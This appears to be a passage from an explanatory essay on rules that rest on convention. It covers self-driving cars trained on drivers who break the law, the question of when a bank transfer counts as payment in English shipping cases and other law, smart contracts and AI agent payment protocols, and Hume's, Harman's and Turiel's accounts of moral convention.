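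Earlier in the month of the power cut, Waymo had recalled its software because some cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. State laws in America clearly require drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, with stated exceptions such as some divided roads. A car has to detect the bus and its signals, stop, and stay stopped, without having to negotiate with anyone or know local habits. Police in Austin have also complained that some Waymos failed to recognise funeral processions and drove into areas closed by the police. Neither these complaints nor the school-bus recall is good evidence that machines cannot handle tacit conventions.

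### Learning from drivers who break the law

In 2022, Tesla could remove its rolling stop by disabling a function. In 2024, it released a version of Full Self-Driving in which a neural network trained on video of human driving replaced most of the hand-written code for city streets. No single line of code produces a driving habit in such a network, so an engineer cannot remove the habit by deleting a line.

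Suppose that a company has 1,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs. In 200 of them the driver stops completely, and in the other 800 the driver rolls through at 2 m/s. What the system learns depends on how the company trains it:

- If it minimises the average squared difference from the drivers' speeds, it will learn to cross at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 m/s, which is illegal and which none of the drivers did.
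- If it reproduces the drivers' actions in proportion, it will stop completely one time in five.
- If it always chooses the most common action, it will never stop completely.

Each system has learned accurately from its examples, and none of them obeys the law.

The company could discard the 800 illegal recordings, but doing this automatically requires a formal definition of a complete stop, including how long the wheels must be still. The remaining 200 recordings may also be unrepresentative. Many of those drivers probably stopped because another car was coming, so the system would have few examples of drivers stopping at an empty junction, where they are most tempted to roll through. The company could instead keep all the recordings and add a separate rule that forces the car to stop. That works well for stop signs because the rule is easy to state.

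Discarding every illegal action from the recordings would also remove the drivers who crossed a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck, and a car trained on the rest might wait behind the truck, as Waymos used to. To keep those drivers and discard the ones who rolled through stop signs, somebody has to decide which violations the car should copy. Frequency is a poor guide, since rolling stops may be far more common than trucks that block the road. Manas and colleagues regard this conflict between lawful and natural driving as unresolved. A car that follows the rules too strictly may disrupt traffic or let aggressive drivers exploit it, but adapting to human habits may lead it to break the law.

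A car also has to predict what other drivers will do, and the illegal recordings are valuable for this. If four drivers in five roll through a stop sign, a car that expects them all to stop may pull out in front of one that doesn't. Manas and colleagues observe that prediction models trained on human driving reflect how often people obey each rule. Such a model will predict that drivers stop at red lights, because nearly all of them do. The company may therefore want to use the same 800 recordings to train the part of the system that predicts other cars, but not the part that chooses the car's own actions.

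Rare violations are harder to predict, because a model that has seen very few will tend to predict that they won't happen. Gressenbuch and Althoff, whose work Manas and colleagues describe, wrote traffic rules in temporal logic and measured how close each observed car was to breaking them. They then trained a neural network to predict violations from these measurements. For example, a car approaching a stop sign at high speed is likely to run it. On motorway data, their method improved the prediction of events such as illegal lane changes. A predictor based on the assumption that drivers obey no-U-turn signs would have given almost no chance to the turn that the Waymo made in San Bruno.

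## When does a payment count as made?

Banks record transfers digitally, to the second, so a program that checks for late payment doesn't have to interpret the bad weather, ambiguous gestures or impatient drivers found in traffic. But it can't simply compare the date of payment with the deadline, because a transfer consists of several events, often on different days, and "pay by 31 May" doesn't specify which of them is the payment. Before the program can apply this regulative rule, somebody has to give it a counts-as rule, such as "a credit to the payee's account counts as payment".

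Suppose a small firm owes a supplier £1,000, due on Sunday 31 May 2026. The firm's bookkeeper orders a transfer on the evening of Friday 29 May, after the bank's cut-off time. The bank debits the firm's account on Monday 1 June, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier on Tuesday 2 June. Whether the firm paid on time depends on which event counts as payment, and on whether a Sunday deadline moves to Monday.

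| Event that counts as payment | Deadline stays on Sunday | Deadline moves to Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's order (Friday) | On time | On time |
| Debit from the firm's account (Monday) | One day late | On time |
| Credit to the supplier's account (Tuesday) | Two days late | One day late |

The cut-off may also change the top row. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a British bank may treat an order that arrives after its cut-off as received on the next business day. If payment happens when the bank receives the order, rather than when the bookkeeper sends it, the firm paid on Monday.

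Paying one day late can cost a business more than a day's interest. Under a British act of 1998, a supplier can charge a business customer interest on an overdue £1,000 at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's rate, or roughly 30 pence a day. The supplier can also claim a fixed £70 as soon as the debt is overdue.

In practice, a British bank would probably send £1,000 through Faster Payments, which usually takes seconds at any hour of the week. All three events would then happen on Friday, and every cell of the table would read "on time". The example fits international transfers and older systems better.

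The events also do not always happen in the order shown in the table. The judgment in Tidal Energy v Bank of Scotland (2013), published by The National Archives, gives the timetable of one transfer through CHAPS, the British system for large same-day payments. The customer's branch faxed the order to a processing team at 11.43. At 15.20 the team settled the transfer between the two banks by moving the money between their accounts at the Bank of England. The customer's bank debited the customer, and the other bank credited the payee, only after this settlement. Settlement between the banks is another event that could count as payment.

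### Twenty-two minutes

English judges have had to choose among these events mainly in disputes over ship hire. Under a time charter, the charterer hires a ship and its crew for a period and pays in advance, often monthly. A common form of contract lets the owner withdraw the ship if the charterer fails to pay on time. When freight rates have risen, the owner can profit by withdrawing the ship and hiring it out at a higher rate, so both sides have reason to argue over whether a payment was a few hours late.

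In *Tenax Steamship Company Limited v The Owners of the Ship "Brimnes"* (Court of Appeal, 1974), known as The Brimnes, the hire was due on 1 April 1970. The charterers' London bank, Hambros, did not act until 10.53 the next morning, when it sent a telex to the owners' bank in New York with an order to pay the owners. It was 4.53 in New York. Late that afternoon the owners' agents in London learned that no payment had arrived on 1 April, and they sent the charterers a telex withdrawing the ship. The trial judge found that this telex arrived at about 17.45.

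The payment was late on any view. But an earlier decision about a ship called the Georgios C suggested that a late payment could still protect a charterer if it came before the withdrawal, so the lawyers argued over whether the payment or the withdrawal had come first. The charterers said they had paid when the New York bank received the telex, or at the latest when it opened at 9.00. The owners said payment happened only when the bank decided to debit Hambros and credit the owners. A member of staff recorded that decision by marking a document.

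The trial judge agreed with the owners, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. The owners had no unconditional right to the money until somebody marked the document. Nobody had noted when that happened, so the judge took the midpoint of the possible period, which put the payment 22 minutes after the withdrawal. Lord Justice Edmund Davies worried that the judge should have called the problem insoluble instead of taking the midpoint.

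The hearings took 14 days in the lower court and 11 on appeal. Lord Justice Megaw thought the hour of payment didn't matter in the end, because the contract required "punctual" payment and the charterers had already missed the date. Ryder explained in *When Payment Is Made* that bankers still cared about the ruling because exchange rates were volatile, so the time of a payment could be worth money.

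It was unclear which side the New York bank acted for. It was the owners' bank, but Edmund Davies treated it as the charterers' sub-agent while it carried out the telexed instructions. *The Receiving Bank's Role in Credit Transfer Transactions* describes a similar disagreement between textbooks. Chorley generally regarded the collecting bank as the payee's agent, but thought it might receive the money as a borrower. Chitty was sure the bank was an agent, but less sure which party it acted for.

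### Cash, or something like it

The contract for the Brimnes required payment "in cash", but nobody took this to mean banknotes. In *K v A* (2019), the High Court summarised the test from the Brimnes case, under which any commercially recognised method of payment counts if it gives the payee an unconditional right to use the funds immediately. Applying this counts-as rule requires knowledge of how banks behave.

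Bankers may use a different rule. *Mardorf Peach & Co. Ltd. v. Attica Sea Carriers Corporation of Liberia* (1976), a Court of Appeal case about a ship called the Laconia, involved a settlement scheme whose member banks treated a payment order as equivalent to cash. The judges had to consider whether the order also counted as cash for the customer before his bank had processed it.

In *Mardorf Peach & Company Ltd v Attica Sea Carriers Corporation of Liberia* (1977), the House of Lords decided for the owners on a simpler ground. The charterers' payment had reached the owners' bank at about 3 pm, at least one banking day late, and the owners withdrew the ship at 6.55 pm. Lord Wilberforce held that paying before the withdrawal did not make a late payment punctual. Several of the judges also gave tentative opinions on when a payment counts as made. According to the High Court, Lord Salmon and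 Lord Russell chose the moment the bank receives the funds, whereas Lord Fraser chose the end of the normal time for processing them. A program applying Lord Fraser's view would need data on how long banks normally take to process funds.

Even a payment credited on the due date may not count as made that day. *A/S Awilco of Oslo v. Fulvia SPd di Navigazione of Cagliari* (Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, 1981) reports a dispute over the hire of a ship called the Chikuma. The hire was due on 22 January. A telex sent the day before ordered payment but included the words "value 26", which meant between the banks that the entries would carry the date 26 January. The owners withdrew the ship on the 24th, and they won the case. Under the High Court's rule, a payment with a later value date is made on that date, because until then the payee has no unconditional right to the full sum. In the worked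 example, the supplier's bank could credit the account on Tuesday and still give the money a later value date.

K v A concerned the destination of a payment. A buyer owed $1,167,900 for sunflower meal, and a fraudster altered the emails between buyer and seller so that the buyer sent the money to the wrong account. The contract required payment to "Sellers' bank", and the buyer argued that it had paid because the account was at that bank, though at a different branch. The High Court disagreed, because nobody can send money to a bank for a customer without identifying the customer's account. The buyer had to supply the right details but did not have to guarantee that the bank would process them correctly. The bank had converted the dollars into sterling, and by the time the money was redirected, exchange rates had left the seller about $161,600 short. The judge sent back to the arbitrators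 the question of whether telling the broker the right details counted as telling the buyer.

### Moving a Sunday

The parties in the shipping cases also treated Sunday due dates differently. Hire for the Brimnes fell due on Sunday 1 March 1970, and the owners' agents were content to receive it on Monday. Hire for the Laconia fell due six weeks later, on Sunday 12 April, and the charterers conceded that they had to pay by the previous Friday because London banks were closed at weekends. The two contracts had almost the same clause, and no court had to decide either point. If the worked example followed the Laconia, the deadline would be Friday 29 May, and only the bookkeeper's order would be in time.

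Elsewhere, the deadline usually moves later. In *The Clifford Maersk* (1982), an agreed time limit for starting a lawsuit ended on a Sunday. The judge rejected the argument that it had expired on the Friday, and allowed the claimant to start on the next day the court was open. Estates Gazette reports a house sale whose standard conditions, dating from 1925, moved completion from a Sunday to the next working day.

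Traders use more detailed rules. Many oil contracts move a Sunday payment to Monday but a Saturday payment to Friday. In derivatives markets, the "modified following" convention moves a payment to the next business day, or to the previous one if the next falls in another month. A payment due on Sunday 31 May 2026 would move back to Friday 29 May, because Monday is 1 June. All these rules are simple to program, but the calendar alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

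Even counting days requires a convention. The contract in The National Archives' *Moeve Trading SAU v Mael Trading FZ LLC* made the price of a cargo payable 60 calendar days after the date of the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods. It also specified "B/L DATE = 0", which made the date of the bill day zero. If the bill is dated 1 April 2026, the price is due on 31 May. Without that term, someone could count 1 April as day one and arrive at 30 May.

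### Credits, orders and postmarks

In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-306/06, in which 01051 Telecom claimed interest from Deutsche Telekom for late payments. German lawyers had generally held that a debtor who ordered a transfer in time had paid in time. But a European directive on late payment allowed interest when a creditor had not received the money by the due date. The court held that the money had to be in the creditor's account by that date. The directive excused debtors from interest for delays that were not their responsibility.

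The directive doesn't cover consumers, so German law now uses both rules. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a tenant pays rent on time if he orders the transfer by the due date and has enough money in his account. German law moves a Sunday deadline to the next working day. Under these rules, the bookkeeper's firm would pay its supplier a day late, but a tenant whose bank took the same steps on the same days would pay his rent on time.

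In the United States, section 4A-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, treats a debtor as having paid when the payee's bank accepts the payment order. Among other ways, the bank accepts when it pays the payee or when it receives the money from the sending bank, whichever is earlier. If the supplier's bank received the £1,000 on Monday afternoon and credited it on Tuesday morning, the payment would date from the bank's receipt of the money on Monday, which is not one of the three events in the table.

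Under section 7502 of the US Internal Revenue Code, a tax payment that arrives late by post counts as made on the date of the postmark, provided that the envelope was correctly addressed and stamped. This rule relies on the postmark showing roughly when the letter was posted. In late 2025 the United States Postal Service warned that a postmark may instead show when a sorting centre first processed the letter, which can be days later. Because postal practice has changed, a taxpayer can now post a cheque on the last day and receive a postmark that makes it late, even though the statute is the same.

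These laws differ partly because they protect different people. Counting a payment as made when it is ordered protects a careful debtor from a slow bank, while counting it only when it is credited spares the creditor from waiting for money that has left the debtor but not arrived. Either rule works if both parties know it in advance.

### Days of grace

People also depart from the stated date. English merchants used to allow a few extra days to pay a bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum on a certain date. This favour became a right, and the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 fixed it at three days, so a bill payable on 31 May fell due on 3 June. If the third day was a Sunday, the bill was due on the business day before. Parliament abolished the extra days in 1971, and a bill that falls due on a Sunday is now payable on the next business day. An engineer who read only the date on an old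 bill would have missed the three days that merchants knew to add.

Other grace periods come from contracts. Many American mortgages require payment on the first of the month but impose no late charge until after the fifteenth. In *Western Bulk Carriers K/S v Li Hai Maritime Inc*, shipowners who had received $99,515.10 of a $116,025 instalment gave the charterers 72 hours' notice before they would withdraw the ship. A program can easily represent these periods as a second deadline with its own consequence.

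Unwritten tolerance of late payment is harder to formalise. The charterers of the Brimnes had paid late many times, and from August 1969 they never paid on the first of the month. No one complained until January 1970, when freight rates had risen. After further warnings, the owners withdrew the ship in April because a payment was one day late. An accounting program that had treated the tolerated lateness as the real rule would have lost the charterers the ship.

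Past practice did protect the charterers in the Tankexpress case, which the Court of Appeal discussed. The contract required cash in London, but the parties had come to accept a different method, and the charterers used it in the usual way. The House of Lords held that they were not in default even though the money arrived late. Lord Wright, one of the judges, rejected the idea that charterers were generally free to pay a couple of days late. An accepted way of paying could change what counted as payment, but a habit of overlooking lateness did not move the deadline. Someone who saw only a list of past payments might struggle to tell these two customs apart.

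Firms routinely pay each other late. Surveys by the credit insurer Atradius have repeatedly found that business customers in Western Europe pay around half of their invoices after the due date. The British government estimated in 2025 that late payment costs the economy about £11 billion a year and closes 38 businesses a day. These figures are a reason not to treat the practice as a harmless convention. Large customers often pay late because small suppliers can't risk offending them, and the suppliers would much prefer to be paid on time. A supplier's program still has to take the practice into account. If it sent a formal demand at one minute past midnight, the supplier would be within its rights but might lose a good customer.

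### Four formal tools

Logicians and computer scientists have developed several ways to represent payment rules, and each covers a different part of the worked example.

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a logic of counts-as rules. Its central formula, A ⇒ₛ B, means that A counts as B in the institution s, which may be a legal system, a company or a trade. Two of the German rules look like this:

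```
order   =>[tenancy law]        paid
credit  =>[late-payment law]   paid
```

On Sunday night, the payment has been ordered but not yet credited. A program can infer from the first line that a tenant has paid under tenancy law, but it cannot infer from the second that a firm has paid under late-payment law. These conclusions don't contradict each other, because each holds only within its own institution. Jones and Sergot expressed this with an operator, Dₛ, for what holds as a constraint of institution s. From A ⇒ₛ B it follows that Dₛ(A → B), but not that A → B is true everywhere.

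They were especially interested in institutional power, which is a person's ability to create an institutional fact by performing the right act. For example, the mark on the document in New York counted as the bank's decision, and the decision counted as payment, only because the right employee had made the mark. The logic can combine these links only after someone has given them to the program, along with the institution that governs the case. The judges in The Brimnes could not have used the logic to determine whether the arrival of a telex was one of the links.

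The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986, handles time. It describes which events start and end a state of affairs. In a simplified notation, the worked example becomes:

```
starts(delivery, debt)
ends(order, debt)

happens(delivery,  1 May)
happens(order,    29 May)
happens(debit,     1 June)
happens(credit,    2 June)
```

A state holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. To test for late payment, the program checks whether the debt still holds at the end of 31 May. The order ended it on the 29th, so the firm is on time. If an engineer changes `ends(order, debt)` to `ends(credit, debt)`, the debt still holds and the firm is late. For the right-hand column of the table, she checks the end of 1 June instead, so one program can produce all six verdicts.

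The event calculus assumes that the only events that happened are those in its record. If the bookkeeper cancels the transfer on Saturday, the program will keep treating the debt as paid unless someone records the cancellation and adds a rule that cancelling the transfer revives the debt. The program also needs the times of events, or at least their order. Even if the New York bank had used such a program in 1970, it would not have helped the court unless somebody had recorded when the employee marked the document.

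Munindar Singh's commitments represent who owes what to whom. The firm's debt would be written C(firm, supplier, goods delivered, £1,000 paid by 31 May), which means the firm is committed to paying the supplier £1,000 by that date if the goods are delivered. Delivery makes the commitment unconditional, payment discharges it, and the supplier can release the firm from it or assign the commitment to someone else.

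In The Brimnes, two judges disagreed about the effect of an assignment. The owners had borrowed the price of the ship from the New York bank and assigned the hire to it as security. Edmund Davies ignored the assignment because he thought everybody had behaved as if it didn't exist. If payment had come before the withdrawal, he would have held that the owners lost their right to withdraw the ship when the bank accepted the money for them. Megaw gave the assignment its legal effect, so he thought the bank had accepted the money on its own behalf and the owners had not given up that right. A program that used commitments could have derived either result, depending on whom it listed as the creditor.

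Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, want a system's norms to be clear, or even objectively evaluable, so that participants don't dispute whether somebody has violated them. Participants can objectively evaluate "£1,000 paid by 31 May" only once they have agreed which event counts as payment and which calendar applies. Chopra and Singh's proposal allows for such agreement, because the people affected negotiate the norms and revise them after seeing the results.

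### Paying before the invoice arrives

Guido Governatori and colleagues classify obligations by when they must be met. A maintenance obligation, such as keeping an account in credit, must be met throughout a period. An achievement obligation, such as paying a bill, need only be met once before the deadline. An achievement obligation is preemptive if a person can satisfy it by acting before it comes into force.

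Suppose the supplier's terms are 30 days from the invoice, and the invoice arrives on 1 May. The firm, expecting it, paid £1,000 on 28 April. If the obligation is preemptive, the firm owes nothing. Otherwise, the obligation begins on 1 May, the earlier payment doesn't count, and the program requires another £1,000. Nobody thinks the firm should pay twice for the same goods, so an engineer would normally classify this obligation as preemptive.

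But she can't do the same for every payment. A lender who has fixed the interest on a loan may refuse early repayment because he would lose the interest. An early transfer may also fail for practical reasons. In K v A, the judge expected the seller's account details to come with the invoice, and the buyer could not pay without them. Even if the firm already has the details, the supplier may be unable to match a transfer that has no invoice number, and its system may keep sending reminders. One charter, in a judgment on The National Archives website, made the first payment due three banking days after the ship was delivered and the charterer received a signed and stamped hire statement. A lawyer would have to decide whether hire paid before that statement arrived would satisfy the clause.

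The classification also covers what happens after a missed deadline. The firm still owes £1,000 on 1 June, so its obligation persists, and paying late will discharge the debt. Whether paying late also repairs the breach is a separate question. In the Georgios C in 1971, the Court of Appeal held that it did, so the owners could no longer withdraw the ship "in default of payment" once the charterers had paid. Six years later the House of Lords rejected that interpretation, and a programmer would have had to reclassify the clause even though its wording was the same.

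### When banks can no longer take it back

Banks need to know when a transfer is final, because one of them may fail before the transfer is complete. In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt after it had received Deutschmarks from other banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. In some countries, insolvency law added to this risk by treating a bank as insolvent from the start of the day it failed, which could undo payments made earlier that day.

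The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 dealt with this for payment systems that member states designate. Each system must define when a transfer order enters it and when the order can no longer be revoked. An order that enters before insolvency proceedings open remains binding despite them. Rules like these give a program a precise event with a time attached.

They do so only for the system and its members. In the Tidal Energy transfer, the money had moved between the banks by 15.20, but the payee's account was credited later. Finality at 15.20 protects the receiving bank if the sending bank fails, but whether the debtor has paid by then depends on the debtor's contract with the payee. A contract that simply requires payment by a date leaves that question open. The contract in *Fasterfreight Pte Ltd v Bulk Trident Shipping Ltd* (The National Archives) largely settles it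 by requiring the owners or their nominee to receive the hire in a bank account in Germany, in funds available to them.

### Deadlines on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it runs when someone sends it a transaction. Its deadline is typically a number of seconds since the start of 1970. A contract for the worked example could contain this rule:

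```
if block_time < 1780268400:  accept payment
otherwise:                   reject payment
```

The number represents midnight in London at the end of 31 May 2026. Because Britain is on summer time in May, a programmer who used midnight in universal time, 1780272000, would give the firm another hour. The programmer also has to choose which event counts as payment. This contract uses the time of the block that includes the transaction, so a payment sent ten seconds before midnight may miss the deadline while it waits for a block. The deadline falls on a Sunday, when the blockchain still processes payments, and the contract will not move it to Monday unless somebody has written that rule into it.

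A payment that has been included in a block can still be reversed, because the network may replace a recent block. On Ethereum, a block usually becomes final about 13 minutes after it appears. Bitcoin blocks never become formally final, but the chance of a reversal falls with every block added on top. Many sellers wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before they treat a large payment as made. Six is a custom that works well enough, and some sellers wait for fewer blocks when the sum is small.

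Smart contracts are an example of regimentation, since the program rejects a late payment. This avoids 25 days of argument about the hour of payment. It also removes the tolerance that the owners of the Brimnes showed for months, unless the programmer has provided for it. A creditor who would accept the money on 1 June may have no way to do so through the contract. The contract also cannot establish whether a digital token worth about a pound counts as a pound towards the debt.

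### Agents that pay

AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can carry out tasks such as shopping, now have their own payment protocols. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It mainly addresses whether an agent has the user's authority to buy. The user signs a cryptographic record, called a mandate, that describes what the agent may buy and can also limit the choice of sellers and set an expiry time. Further mandates record the contents of the basket and the payment. If the user later denies having wanted the goods, the seller and the bank can check the signatures.

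The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in the same month, lets an agent pay with a token instead of the user's card number. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, and until a stated time. Both protocols thus specify who authorised a purchase, for how much and for how long. Existing card networks and banks still move the money, and a seller often gets approval within seconds but the money days later.

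Suppose the bookkeeper's firm gives an agent a mandate to pay the supplier, valid until the end of 31 May. The agent submits the payment on Friday evening and the bank acts on it on Monday. The payment was authorised if the expiry time applies to the agent's act, but not if it applies to the bank's. If the supplier's contract requires a credit by Sunday, the payment is late even though the agent acted within its authority. An agent therefore needs to know both when its mandate expires and when the debt is due, since these are separate times.

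The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, comes closer to defining payment. When an agent requests something, such as a page of data, the server replies with a price and the account to pay. The agent then sends a signed authorisation that is valid only between two stated times. The server checks it and normally has the transfer settled on a blockchain before sending the data. For a purchase worth a fraction of a cent, a seller may reasonably accept a valid signature without waiting for settlement.

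These protocols all suit purchases in which the buyer pays on the spot, like the passenger boarding a bus. A 30-day invoice allows more time for something to go wrong, and when the payment counts as made depends more on things outside the protocol: the contract, the law that governs it, and what the two firms have tolerated before. An agent that pays a few days early can avoid most of these questions, but its firm gives up the money sooner than its competitors do. An agent that collects debts can't avoid them, because it has to decide whether somebody else was late.

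## What follows for ethics if a rule rests on convention?

A supplier may complain that a customer's payment is late, but whether it is late can depend on a convention, such as the one that moves a Sunday deadline to Monday, and a different convention would have worked as well. Some people conclude that such a rule has no real moral force. Others reason that if rules as serious as those about promises and property also rest on convention, perhaps all of ethics does. The conventionality of ethics is the thesis that some or all moral requirements hold because of a group's conventions. A designer's view of this thesis affects what she thinks a well-behaved machine needs to know.

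### Hume on promises

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that promises would make no sense to people without conventions. He considered four acts of mind that might create the obligation when somebody says "I promise", and rejected them all. Resolving to do something binds nobody. Desire can't be the source, since people bind themselves to do things they openly dislike. Willing the action can't be either, because a promise concerns the future and the will affects only present actions. The fourth is willing the obligation itself, which Hume thought absurd because, in his view, obligations depend on people's feelings about actions, and nobody can change those feelings by an act of will.

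His own explanation begins with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on both days. But the second farmer expects no help tomorrow in return for helping today, so he stays at home, and they both lose their harvests. The remedy is a form of words, the promise. Anyone who uses it and then fails to perform will not be trusted again, so self-interest is the first obligation to keep a promise. A moral feeling develops later, with the help of education and politicians, and adds a second obligation.

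Hume found support in the odd details of promising. A promise binds someone who secretly intends to break it, but not someone who is obviously joking. If a private act of will created the obligation, a secret reservation would cancel it. Theologians held that a baptism was invalid if the priest secretly withdrew his intention, but trade could not survive a similar rule about promises. A wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon is bound, whereas a man who promises to pay a robber is not, although both promise out of fear. Hume thought that only public convenience could explain the difference.

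Hume contrasted natural duties with those that depend on an existing custom (Cohon 2006). A father, for example, is inclined to look after his children whether or not any convention exists. Hume also said elsewhere in the *Treatise* that the rules of justice, including those about property, are artificial but not arbitrary. People who trade over time need some rule about paying debts, even if nothing in human nature determines which bank entry counts as payment.

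Hume's account is weakest where reputation doesn't matter. A firm that will close next week loses little if nobody trusts it afterwards. Hume later discussed a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when it is safe, and he admitted that a man who felt no reluctance to cheat would be hard to convince. In such cases, only moral feeling can make people keep their word.

### Harman's implicit agreement

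*Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish translation of a 1975 article by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, extends the idea from promises to morality in general. Harman argued that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement. For this, it is enough that each person intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. He set aside the differences between moral agreements and the conventions of traffic or etiquette because they did not affect his argument.

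Harman treated "ought" as a four-term relation, Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that agent A has the best reasons to take action D, given considerations C and motivating attitudes M. For example, A could be a firm, D paying £1,000 by 31 May, C everything relevant to the decision, and M the firm's intention to keep to an agreement that its suppliers also accept. In Harman's view, asking whether the firm ought to pay without assuming any M is like asking whether a dog is large without saying what one is comparing it with.

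Harman's main evidence is that most people treat the duty not to harm others as stronger than the duty to help them. They think, for example, that a doctor should not cut up one patient to save five others with his organs. Harman explained this as the result of bargaining. Everyone, whether rich or poor, strong or weak, gains from a rule against harming each other. A strict rule of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak at the expense of the rest, who would accept only a less demanding version. Harman knew of no other explanation, but there are others. For instance, few people would go to a hospital where doctors sometimes cut up healthy patients, so a rule against it might save more lives in the long run.

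The relativism applies only to what Harman called inner judgments, which imply that the agent has reasons to act as the speaker recommends. He imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up despising everyone outside the organisation. According to Harman, we can call this man a criminal and his killings terrible, but saying that he ought not to kill a bank manager would be a misuse of language. Many readers will find that hard to accept.

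Some philosophers also question how an agreement could create morality. De Araujo's *Elucidating the narrative structure of arguments for moral contractarianism* presents the worry that an agreement binds people only if they already understand that agreements bind. Harman's answer was that by "agreement" he meant a match between intentions, and a person who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva raised a related objection, that people could not negotiate moral conventions unless they already had concepts like "good" and "evil".

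In *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022), Boghossian, who rejects relativism, replied on Harman's behalf that a group could establish a norm without words, by punishing and getting angry at those who break it and by teaching children to follow it. Even if people needed some moral beliefs to start, evolution might have supplied them, and an inborn belief need not be true. This reply removes an objection but gives no positive reason to believe that morality is a convention.

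Harman also tried to explain why people who have agreed on something find it so hard to say what it is. He compared them to the members of an acrobatic team or an orchestra, who can recognise a breach of their understanding without being able to state the understanding in general terms. He thought a moral understanding mostly specifies goals and areas of responsibility, such as who brings up the children, and seldom consists of absolute rules. An engineer who asked such a group for its rules would get an incomplete answer even if everyone tried to help.

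### One duty on two sides of the road

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman said that differences in traffic rules do not support moral relativism. Drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France, but both may be subject to the same principle, such as driving on the side that law and custom designate. He held that a real difference in morality requires that some demand apply to one person but not to another who also has moral duties, and that no deeper moral principle they share explain why, given their circumstances.

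The rule about sides of the road fails this last condition, and the two German rules about payment probably do too. A tenant and a firm both have a duty to pay what they owe on time, but the law specifies a different event for each.

Opponents of Harman can generalise from these cases and argue that conventions only determine how people in a particular place carry out duties that don't come from convention, such as not endangering others. *Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira, 2017) develops this idea in detail. A person's principles often rule out some actions but leave others open, and which of those is best may depend on what other people do. For example, a customer in a shop joins the queue, but an equally fair-minded customer who tries to queue in a crowded bar may never be served, because other people go straight to the counter. Ferreira argues that in such cases the only reliable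 way to follow one's principles is to follow the local convention.

Harman thought that some differences pass his test. He believed that some professional criminals do not accept the ban on killing, yet are not ignorant, confused or irrational. An opponent can say that one general principle explains even this case, perhaps that people should follow the demands they accept. Harman replied that such a principle need not be moral, and might only be a requirement to be rational. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the ban on killing applies to people who reject it. Traffic rules can't settle this, because both sides expect them to vary as they do.

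### Pyjamas at school

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel collected evidence that even young children separate moral rules from conventional ones. From the 1970s onwards, he and his colleagues described misdeeds to children. In some of the stories a child hurt someone or treated him unfairly, for instance by hitting him. In others a child broke a rule of the school, for instance by wearing pyjamas to class or calling a teacher by her first name. The interviewers then asked questions like these:

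- How bad was it?
- Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it, or if there were no rule?
- Would it be all right in another school or another country?
- Why is it wrong?

Children typically answered that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts. They thought wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school had no rule against it. Judith Smetana found a similar pattern in nursery-school children in 1981. Turiel concluded that people think about morality, which concerns welfare, justice and rights, separately from convention.

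The answers to these questions are mixed for the rule of keeping left. Most people would say that driving on the right is fine where everybody does it, but that a driver who does it in Britain is behaving very badly because he may kill someone. Turiel recognised that breaking a convention can cause harm in this way.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged the distinction in 2007, in "Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction". They argued that researchers had relied too much on playground misdeeds, so they asked adults about more serious harm. In one of their stories, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. About half of the participants accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when whipping was common, but fewer than one in ten accepted it on a modern ship. In another story, instructors abuse soldiers to prepare them for capture, and participants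 were much more tolerant of the abuse if the authorities had allowed it. Participants who accepted the harm in these cases but not in the others treated a rule against harm as something that custom or authority can change.

Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2009 and also asked people for their reasons. Participants who saw an act as unjust or as a violation of rights generally thought it wrong whatever the authorities said. This suggests that Turiel was mistaken about harm in general but roughly right about unjust harm. The two judgments are not entirely independent, though, because a person who already thinks an act wrong everywhere is more likely to call it a violation of rights.

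Other studies cast doubt on the distinction from the opposite direction. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said such acts would be wrong even in a country where they were customary.

The philosopher Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2011 that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds rather than their subject. A person's judgment is conventional if the existence of a social practice is itself part of her ground for it. For example, her judgment that a driver must keep left is conventional if she thinks so simply because that is what people do here, but moral if she thinks so because he would otherwise endanger people, even though that danger depends on the practice. Southwood's account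 handles mixed cases better than Turiel's because it allows two people to hold the same rule on different grounds. However, it makes the difference hard to observe, since both people drive on the left.

These studies and proposals all concern how people think about rules. Children could consistently treat hitting as wrong everywhere and still hold that belief because of their upbringing.

### What makes a convention binding

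Even if everyone agrees that a rule is conventional, someone who finds it inconvenient may ask why they should follow it. Verbeek (2009), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, defines a convention as a stable pattern of expectations that depend on each other, like those of two drivers at a crossroads who both know which of them will give way. These expectations give both drivers good reason to follow the rule, but only while they want to cross quickly and safely. A convention alone therefore binds only people who have the relevant goals.

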